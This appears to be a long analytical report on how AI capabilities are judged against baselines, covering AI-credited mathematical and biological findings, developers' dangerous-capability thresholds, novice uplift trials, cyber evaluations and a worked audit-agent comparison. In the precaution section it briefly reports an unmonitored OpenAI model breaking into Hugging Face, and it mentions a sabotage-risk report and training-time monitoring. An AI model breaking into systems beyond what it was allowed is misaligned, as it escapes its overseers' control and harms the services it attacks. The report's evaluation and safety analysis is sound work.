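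The group had not published these findings, but Mestre had shared them with Claude in drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He is concerned that Anthropic used this material to train later models, though he says he can't be sure.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, but it claimed the repeating pattern beside the enzyme as Claude's contribution.

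Whether the finding was new depends on the baseline. The pattern seems to be new to the published literature, but it was not new to specialists if Mestre's account is right. The messages and figures that reporters reviewed support that account. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, also said that many people in the field knew about these systems. Anyone who had asked the right specialist could have learned about them without an AI search.

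Whether Claude found the pattern independently is a separate question that matters more for judging what Claude can do. An independent rediscovery in 21 hours would be impressive even if Mestre found the pattern first. Anthropic could test for independence by repeating the search with a model whose training data ended before the Copenhagen group found the pattern. If that model also found it, Mestre's drafts couldn't explain the result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be less capable.

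Nobody has yet established what the system does. Comparisons with the gene-editing tool CRISPR are therefore premature, whoever found the system first.

### Navier–Stokes

A similar dispute surrounds OpenAI's most famous mathematical result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A Millennium Prize Problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, asks whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time.

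OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an unreleased model had proved that a smooth solution to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it, which the official statement of the problem allows. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

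Specialists had seriously tried this problem, but the agents also had recent human work to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but their method required a force that was not smooth, and making it smooth was the remaining hurdle.

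The strongest alternative was probably another human-AI workflow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had a breakthrough on 15 August. A week later, they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with an external force. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work.

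On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no external force acts on the fluid. If their result holds up, OpenAI's proof may have come only a few months before someone else would have solved the problem. This is uncertain because OpenAI's proof may have helped Buckmaster and Alpöge.

Buckmaster had put his drafts into Codex, and he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely.

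The proof is probably correct, but the write-up has a problem. After a proof passes Lean's check, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the formal proof matches the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

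According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the Clay Institute will consider a solution for the Millennium Prize only after publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI does not plan to claim the prize.

OpenAI's partial solution of another Millennium problem is closer to completing an expert's work. The first part of the Yang–Mills problem is to give a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of that part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except its complexity, and thinks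 ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The AI therefore seems to have done a large amount of expert work that nobody else had done. There is no similar work to build on for the second part, which Witten expects to take much longer.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, which is about 6% of the problems it tried.

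Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, each fully solved problem cost about $1,700 to $17,000. Some of the most important results did not come from the standard procedure, so they may have cost much more.

About 42% of the problems come with a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Errors soon appeared among the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and two others that depended on it. OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

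Some manuscripts are very hard for people to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. It is also hard to tell whether such a proof is new, because a reader has to understand its ideas before comparing them with earlier ones.

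One of the clearest new results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but within that strip they had ruled out only a thin region along each edge, which narrows higher up the strip. The OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for it to differ from the claimed result. The proof mostly combines existing methods, but the theorem is new and far stronger than anything specialists had proved.

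It was the best result for only about six weeks. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he says he doesn't yet fully understand.

Unpublished work may also matter to this comparison. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge and Claude announced theirs. Those mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a person had already solved the problem, and a search of the published literature would not have revealed it.

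The table gives the status of these results in late November 2026, except that the information in the last row dates from 10 October.

| Result | Checked in Lean | Checked by people outside the team |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force (OpenAI) | Yes | Hansen thinks the formal proof solves the problem, but it differs from the paper |
| Yang–Mills, first part (OpenAI) | Yes | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed that the formal proof addresses the problem, but don't claim to fully understand the written one |
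| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Yes, with several checkers | Nobody has reported confirming that the formal statement matches the problem |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Yes, but the proof relies on a numerical certificate they haven't released | No outside check reported |
| The 372 problems (OpenAI) | 42% completely | Nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the problems |

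### Research questions without a published answer

Outside mathematics, there is usually no equivalent of Lean, so experts have to judge the result themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two machine learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not retrieve the answers from the literature. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out similarly.

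The original authors are demanding judges because they have already answered the question and know where a weak answer is likely to fail. They may also prefer their own approach, so a fairer test would mix the agents' papers with human ones and hide who wrote them. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. The models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests worked towards a score, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to produce an answer that a specialist would accept, and good engineering was not enough for that.

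## Which year's tools should dangerous capabilities be measured against?

A test of dangerous capabilities estimates how much an AI system would help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. The estimate depends on what that person could already do without the new system, and older AI systems keep expanding what people can do. Evaluators can use a fixed-date baseline, which includes only the tools available in a chosen year, or a moving baseline, which includes everything available when the new system comes out.

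In a hypothetical example, 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and three generations of models raise this to 20%, 30% and 40%.

| Generation | Success rate | Gain over no AI (fixed-date baseline) | Gain over the previous tools (moving baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | +10 | +10 |
| Second | 30% | +20 | +10 |
| Third | 40% | +30 | +10 |

Each of the three releases adds 10 points over the last, for a total rise of 30. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that adds at least 15 points, the second release triggers them under the fixed-date baseline, but no release does under the moving one. The three models could also come from different developers, each of which could truthfully say that its own release changed little.

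A specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the fable of the frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. Small changes in the reference point hide a large change in what people can do. Paskov and colleagues also mention the opposite risk, that an outdated baseline no longer reflects realistic conditions.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A government planning its defences needs the 30-point figure, because it has to deal with everything novices can now do. A developer deciding whether to release the third generation needs to know what would happen if it didn't. If anyone can download the second generation, withholding the third keeps success at 30%, which prevents 10 points of the rise. But if the second generation is a commercial service that its developer can still withdraw, restricting both would bring success back to 20%.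 A moving baseline should therefore include only the tools that would remain available whatever the developers decide.

### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets similar thresholds. Both documents give a year for some capabilities but not others.

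| Policy | Capability | Wording on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats (High) | "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
| OpenAI | Speeding up AI research (High) | "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline" |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks (High) | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
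| Anthropic | Replacing scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons | "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" |
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known types of weapon | "significantly help", with no year |

OpenAI's biology baseline predates ChatGPT, so it includes no chatbot, while Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes GPT-4. The undated baselines are harder to apply because a reader can't tell whether a model has to help significantly more than a search engine or than last year's chatbot.

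OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks is defined by what a model can do, so evaluators don't have to choose a year's tools to compare it against. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction. Evaluators can test this without a control group, and the threshold doesn't change as other tools improve. But a model that reaches it may add a lot or a little to what attackers can do, depending on what else they have.

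Other developers have made different choices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of several companies (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It quotes Meta's framework as counting "textbooks, internet, existing AI" in its baseline, which means the baseline changes over time.

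Anthropic changed its policy several times in 2026. The February rewrite dropped a commitment to keep its own models' risk at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. So although the weapons threshold refers to a fixed year, Anthropic's promises about how it will handle a dangerous model depend partly on what its competitors do.

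Anthropic (2026) reports that in April it clarified its threshold for AI research, which had referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The new wording specifies doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The July version uses as its baseline the fastest progress over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency together improve 9-fold in an ordinary year. Two such years in one would mean a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement.

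In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier version covered assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but a model that halved such a team's work without replacing its scarcest expert might have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one.

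OpenAI may also change its wording. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If the new version replaced the 2021 baseline with a later year, the same model would appear to add less danger.

### Two trials with novices in biology

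In *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices carry out laboratory work, some with language models and some with only the internet. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, four people completed it with language models and five with only the internet.

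With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a real benefit. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. A 6-point gain from AI would nearly double the completion rate. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised completion from 6.6% to roughly 22%.

In a later estimate for individual tasks, people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, although the interval included no effect. A modest benefit per task could compound over a sequence. If novices have a 40% chance of completing each of three independent steps, they will complete all three 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. If AI makes them 1.4 times as likely to complete each step, their chance rises to 56% per step and 0.56³ = 17.6% for the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues' results make an increase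 that large unlikely, but are compatible with a smaller one.

Another 2026 study, *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks*, gave a much more alarming result. It tested 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks. According to Gupta and colleagues, AI made them 4.16 times as accurate.

The tasks probably explain the difference better than the age of the models does. A novice who gets the right information from a model may be nearly finished with a task on a computer, but in a laboratory she still has to do the work by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. The models were close in age, since the computer-based study included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues also used models from the middle of that year.

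A large ratio can also reflect a weak starting point. If 4.16 is a ratio of raw accuracy, novices without AI can't have been right more than about 24% of the time, because 4.16 × 24% is about 100%. A 20-point improvement gives a ratio of 5 for someone who started at 5%, but only 1.4 for someone who started at 50%.

These two studies are compatible, because language models from 2025 could greatly improve novices' answers to biology questions without making the novices much better at laboratory work. A safety team that needs to know about laboratory work should give more weight to Hong and colleagues, while remembering that the models in that study are now well out of date.

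### How controls and endpoints change the answer

A larger study by Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, shows that the same model can look dangerous or fairly harmless depending on the comparison. They had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for invented attack scenarios. Nobody carried out the plans, and experts rated them without knowing which ones involved AI.

The study had three groups. One wrote plans with only internet search, and another wrote plans with a pre-release AI model. The third wrote plans with internet search and returned on a second day to revise them with the model. This let Gupta and colleagues measure how much the model helped people starting from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing plan.

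They counted uplift as material only if, in both comparisons, the improvement was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests and was at least 10% of the rating scale. They also recorded how often experts rated the material produced with the model as equivalent to an expert's instruction.

| Type of weapon | Rated at expert level | Material uplift over internet search |
|---|---|---|
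| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results are almost identical in the middle column and opposite in the last one. The expert-level rating has no control group, so it can't show whether people would have done just as well with a search engine. All four types of weapon passed Gupta and colleagues' 10% threshold for expert-level instruction, so a report that gave only this measure would have raised concern about all of them. The comparison with internet search raised concern about only one.

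The choice of control also matters because, in at least one domain, the model significantly helped with one kind of work and was associated with significantly worse results on the other. In the comparison for revised plans, the people revising had four more hours to work and no group revised its plans without AI, so the extra time could account for some of any improvement. Requiring uplift in both comparisons reduces the risk of a false alarm from this, but a model that greatly helped people make plans from scratch without improving their existing plans would not count as providing uplift.

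Another measure compared experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the historical record of real plots. This fixed baseline is unusual because it consists of past attackers instead of a control group. Chemical plans exceeded one of the historical thresholds even though the model gave no material uplift in that area. Perhaps plans written without AI would have exceeded it too.

Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon trained the model against the radiological misuse they had found and updated its filters before wider deployment. When they repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds.

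Earlier trials had mostly found that AI models gave little help. Gupta and colleagues list a RAND study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some with only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit. These results suggest that OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 baseline may differ little for planning a biological attack, although a study of 15 teams could easily miss a real effect.

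All of these trials also had to choose particular tasks and use ordinary volunteers in place of real attackers. As one of the specialists told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on others. Another complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week.

### A simulated attack on a network

Evaluators can test security skills more directly than biological ones, because an AI system can attack a simulated network without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack with 32 steps and estimated that it would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

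With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. But even a 30% success rate could be enough for a patient attacker. If attempts were independent and failures didn't alert anyone, five attempts would give a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of at least one success, but a real network may have defenders who respond to the first failure.

How much Mythos added depends on whom it helps. If the 20-hour estimate is right, a skilled attacker could already have done the work, so Mythos mainly saves her time and money. Someone without those skills might never have finished without it. OpenAI's framework allows for this difference. One of its conditions for tracking a risk is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it was not possible at that scale, for that type of attacker or at that cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.

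The choice of endpoint also affects how early an evaluator notices a danger. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which is halfway through the attack. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks might have seen no danger until Mythos arrived, and would have had less warning than one who counted steps.

### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Anthropic credited Mythos with finding many previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Critics argued that existing tools and much smaller models could find some of the same flaws. Small models could often recognise a flaw when people gave them the relevant piece of code. If the critics are right, part of the danger that people attributed to Mythos already existed with tools and models that anyone could use.

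Those who thought Mythos was a real advance replied that choosing which code to examine is much of the work, because nearly all the code in a large program is harmless and nobody tells an attacker where to look. Recognising a flaw is also easier than turning it into a working attack.

The number of false alarms matters here. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code), one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time but raises a false alarm on 10% of the harmless functions. Run on the whole program, it would probably find the flaw, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. If each alarm takes an hour to check, an analyst would need about six months of full-time work. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, she would need little more than a day. A test that shows the model only the flawed function can't distinguish these two cases.

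Both sides may be partly right, because the small model doesn't have to work alone. An analyst could use a conventional scanner to choose suspicious functions, have the small model examine them, and then check the results herself. A fair comparison would give this workflow and Mythos the same programs and budget, with no hints. It would count false alarms and include corrected versions of the flawed code, to see whether either still reported a problem.

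Many of the flaws had survived for years, which is some evidence that existing methods would have missed them. But as with neglected mathematics problems, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people had looked. A flaw that survived in popular software, which experts regularly examine and scan, is much better evidence than one that survived in an obscure program.

OpenAI's newer claims raise the same question. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. They also used it to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown, so the model helped only with the attack for the other 360.

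Mozilla's classification is useful because it comes from outside OpenAI. To estimate how much the new model added, researchers would also need to run its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, on the same code with the same budget. OpenAI rated the predecessor High, one level below Critical.

### How quickly an advantage spreads

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, determine how quickly a new capability enters a moving baseline. They are about four months behind the best closed models overall, and two of them were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Nobody can reliably withdraw a model's weights after they are published, so these models belong in the baseline for any decision about a new release.

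A baseline that follows at a steady distance makes the measured gain nearly constant. If success rises by r points a month and open-weight models are L months behind, then

gain over open-weight models = r × L

gain over a fixed date = r × months since that date

If the three generations in the opening example came out four months apart, success would rise by 2.5 points a month. If the baseline tools lagged the newest model by four months, that model would always appear to add 10 points, whether novices succeeded 20% of the time or 90%. If the lag grew to seven months, the measured gain would rise to 17.5 points, even though the newest models were improving no faster.

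A developer who reports only the moving figure therefore mostly shows how far free competitors trail its model. That helps in deciding whether to release the model, but readers learn almost nothing from it about how dangerous the available tools have become.

The lag also creates a problem for trials. Hong and colleagues tested models from the middle of 2025 and published their results in February 2026. If open-weight models were about four months behind in biology too, they had probably caught up with the tested models by then. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't simply rerun a human trial on a newer model, because they have to recruit new people. Restarting the trial whenever the baseline changes would be extremely expensive.

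A baseline fixed at an earlier date, such as 2021, is hard to recreate because today's volunteers have learned from chatbots and many search engines now give AI answers. Researchers can block AI tools during the trial, but they can't remove what volunteers have already learned. The control group may therefore do better than people in 2021 would have, which would make the model's total effect look smaller than it is.

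### The case for precaution

A developer usually has to decide about safeguards before the evidence is clear. It can make two mistakes, which are restricting a model that adds no danger and releasing one that does. When the second mistake costs far more, it makes sense to act on a fairly low probability of danger. Safeguards are worth their cost if

p × r × L > C

p is the probability that the model adds serious danger, L is the expected loss if it does and the developer takes no precautions, r is the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and C is the cost of the safeguards. If L is 20 times C and the safeguards would prevent half the loss, they are worthwhile when p is above 1 / (0.5 × 20), or 10%.

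A trial that finds no uplift may not bring p, the probability that the model is dangerous, below that level. Suppose the developer initially puts p at 30%, and its trial would wrongly find uplift for 5% of harmless models.

| Chance that the trial detects real danger | Probability of danger after the trial finds none | Safeguards still worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | Yes |
| 90% | 4% | No |

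A trial's failure to prove uplift is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the trial was likely to detect uplift if there was any. Hong and colleagues' trial was careful, but as calculated above, it would probably have missed any increase in the completion rate smaller than a tripling.

Developers have sometimes acted on this reasoning. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and on 1 September it decided that the model met the threshold. In biology, OpenAI has described putting safeguards in place while it was still investing in laboratory studies of uplift. Under the company's framework, significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened.

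Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.6. It decided the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Precaution has substantial drawbacks. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power and is mandatory when the company trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. OpenAI also paused some training for about two weeks. But precaution is supposed to prevent mistakes like the one OpenAI made when it didn't monitor a model because it had underestimated what the model could do. That model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

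People outside the company are also worse off, such as biologists and security researchers who lose access to a useful tool. Giving vetted users more access can reduce this harm. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers who do authorised security work, so the people most likely to use it for defence can have it while others wait.

The argument can also justify almost any restriction, even when the chance of danger is one in a million, if someone assumes a large enough loss. A developer should therefore have some positive reason to think the danger is real, such as a rapid improvement in test scores or an expert's account of how an attack could work. It should also estimate r honestly, because restrictions on a new model will prevent less of the harm if open-weight models are about to offer the same capability. In the example above, if safeguards would prevent only 10% of the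 loss instead of half, the probability of danger would have to exceed 50% for them to be worthwhile.

A delay of a few months probably helps more in security than in biology. Software companies can use the time to fix the flaws a restricted model finds, and Mozilla has already begun releasing patches for those in Firefox. Developing a vaccine or improving checks on laboratory suppliers usually takes much longer.

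## How is a fair comparison built step by step?

Suppose a developer announces that its new agent audits company accounts better than professionals, and an accounting firm has to decide whether to buy it. The developer, the firm and their results are invented. The firm could test the claim in ten steps:

1. State the claim and the decision it serves.
2. List the alternatives.
3. Remove the ones the firm can't obtain.
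4. Choose the strongest on separate trial tasks.
5. Match time, tools and total cost.
6. Fix the outcome and the smallest gain that matters.
7. Run every option on the same tasks.
8. Score the work without knowing who or what produced it.
9. Count every attempt.
10. Report the gap to each alternative, with its uncertainty and date.

The firm should write down its decisions on the first six steps before it starts the final test.

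### Stating the claim

An auditor checks whether the evidence supports a company's accounts and whether they contain serious errors. Auditors vary a lot in how well they do this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US regulator, inspects selected audits and records those in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the share of such audits at the six largest firms in 2025 ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 34% at BDO. Inspectors found faults in 66% of audits of brokerage firms, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

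The year also matters, since CFO Dive reports that EY's rate was 28% in 2024. It isn't clear how much auditing improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out that the decline across the four biggest firms sped up when it might have been expected to level off. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, also warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspection results may not be comparable between firms or years.

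So the accounting firm can't take its baseline from published rates and has to run its own test. It rewrites the claim as "On sales and expense records from mid-sized companies, the new agent does better than the best way of working we could get for the same money in January 2027." The firm will use the result to decide whether to buy the agent for the next audit season.

### Listing and removing alternatives

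The firm lists six alternatives:

- staff auditors with the firm's current software
- senior auditors with the same software
- last year's agent alone
- staff auditors with last year's agent
- the software that the largest accounting firms use
- a newer model that its developer has released only to selected customers

Auditors without any software would be a weak baseline. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, reports that firms have routinely used data analytics on accounting entries and revenue for several years. It also found that the six largest firms mostly build their own tools or get them from their international networks. A smaller firm can't obtain those tools, so it removes them and the restricted model from the list, which leaves four alternatives.

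The firm may not know how well its current workflow performs. According to Scottish Financial News' *FRC*, the regulator found that even the six largest firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. The test therefore has to include the current workflow, even if everyone at the firm thinks they know how good it is.

### Why the trial tasks must be separate

The firm tries the four alternatives on 60 trial files. Staff auditors with last year's agent do best, succeeding on 78%, so the firm names this workflow as its main baseline. It must not use the 78% in the final comparison, because the top score is partly luck, as it is when the best of several experts is picked by score.

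Picking the alternative with the highest score tends to overstate how good it is, an effect Zrnic and Fithian (2024) call the winner's curse in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. Suppose all four alternatives would succeed on 70% of files in the long run. On 60 files, the highest of their four scores would average about 74%, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between scores. A new agent that was truly 4 points better than all of them would, on average, appear no better than the top scorer.

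In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 14 AI benchmarks. They repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the top model on one half and scored it again on the other. On average, the winning score was about 2.4 points too high. On the full set of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, they estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 records set on this benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

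Choosing the baseline on the final files makes the new agent look worse than it is, and a developer who tries twenty sets of instructions on those files and reports the best one makes it look better. *Best Practice*, published by a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls tuning on the final data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final test. A final test with 155 files would then need about 520 to 780 files in total, but the firm can manage with fewer trial files because it is only choosing between four options.

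With only 60 trial files, the firm may pick the wrong alternative. Even with the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top three systems. The firm therefore runs all four alternatives in the final test but keeps the trial winner as its main baseline.

### Matching costs and fixing the outcome

Each option gets the same client records, two working days and $400 per file. The $400 has to cover wages, computing, licences and any time staff spend correcting an agent's work. It also covers a final review, because ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* notes that using AI doesn't change who is accountable for the quality of an audit.

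The outcome is harder to settle, because nobody knows which errors in a real set of accounts everyone has missed. Inspection results don't solve this problem. The PCAOB (2026) found significant deficiencies in three of 64 Deloitte audits, but it says a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are materially wrong.

One solution is for the accounting firm to plant errors. It asks senior auditors who take no other part in the test to check the files and plant one serious error in two-thirds of them. An option succeeds if it reports the planted error and nothing false, or if it reports no error in a clean file, so an agent can't win by flagging everything. If an option reports an error that nobody planted, the graders check whether it is real. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar test for AI systems that check research, scored by whether they identify claims that the researchers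 have deliberately corrupted.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, especially real ones that a dishonest manager has tried to hide. The firm can model the planted errors on those from its past audits, but the test will still provide little evidence about elaborate fraud.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition of success matters. It tested AI models on work that firms usually assign to junior auditors, using records from six synthetic companies. A model passed a task only if it met every item on a checklist, which averaged ten items. The best model passed 69% of the time, but it passed all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks. Huang and colleagues, several of whom work for an audit software company, stress that a pass doesn't mean the work is free of errors. To find out whether professionals would score below 69%, someone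 would have to give them the same tasks and grade them the same way.

The accounting firm also decides that a gain must be at least 10 percentage points to justify retraining its staff and moving its data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises keeping this judgement separate from statistical significance. With 100,000 files, a gain of half a point would be statistically significant but too small to justify the switch.

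### How many files the test needs

For each file, the firm subtracts the alternative's score from the new agent's. The difference is 1 if only the agent succeeds, −1 if only the alternative does, and 0 if they both succeed or both fail. The number of files needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × variance of the difference / gain²

The average difference over n files has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference. To keep the chance of a false positive at 5%, the firm counts the agent as better only if the average difference is more than 1.645 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true gain must be 0.842 standard errors above it. Setting the gain equal to 2.487 × σ/√n and solving for n gives the formula.

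With right-or-wrong scores, the variance is roughly the share of files on which the two options disagree, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains. If they disagree on about a quarter of the files, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Then:

- for a 10-point gain, n = 6.185 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 155 files
- for a 5-point gain, n = 6.185 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 620 files

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of files needed. At $400 per file, testing each option costs $62,000 with 155 files and $248,000 with 620.

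*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a version of the formula with 1.960 in place of 1.645, which also tests whether the new system is worse. That version would require about 196 and 785 files. The smaller numbers from using 1.645 are enough for the accounting firm, because it won't buy the agent if the agent is either equal or worse.

Using the same files for every option saves a lot of work. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that files on which both options succeed or both fail don't help show which is better, so the comparison depends on how often the options disagree. In 40 comparisons between AI models, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that a formula for separate sets of questions typically gave 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test needed. He also warns that a common shortcut for paired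 tests gives only about half the number of questions needed.

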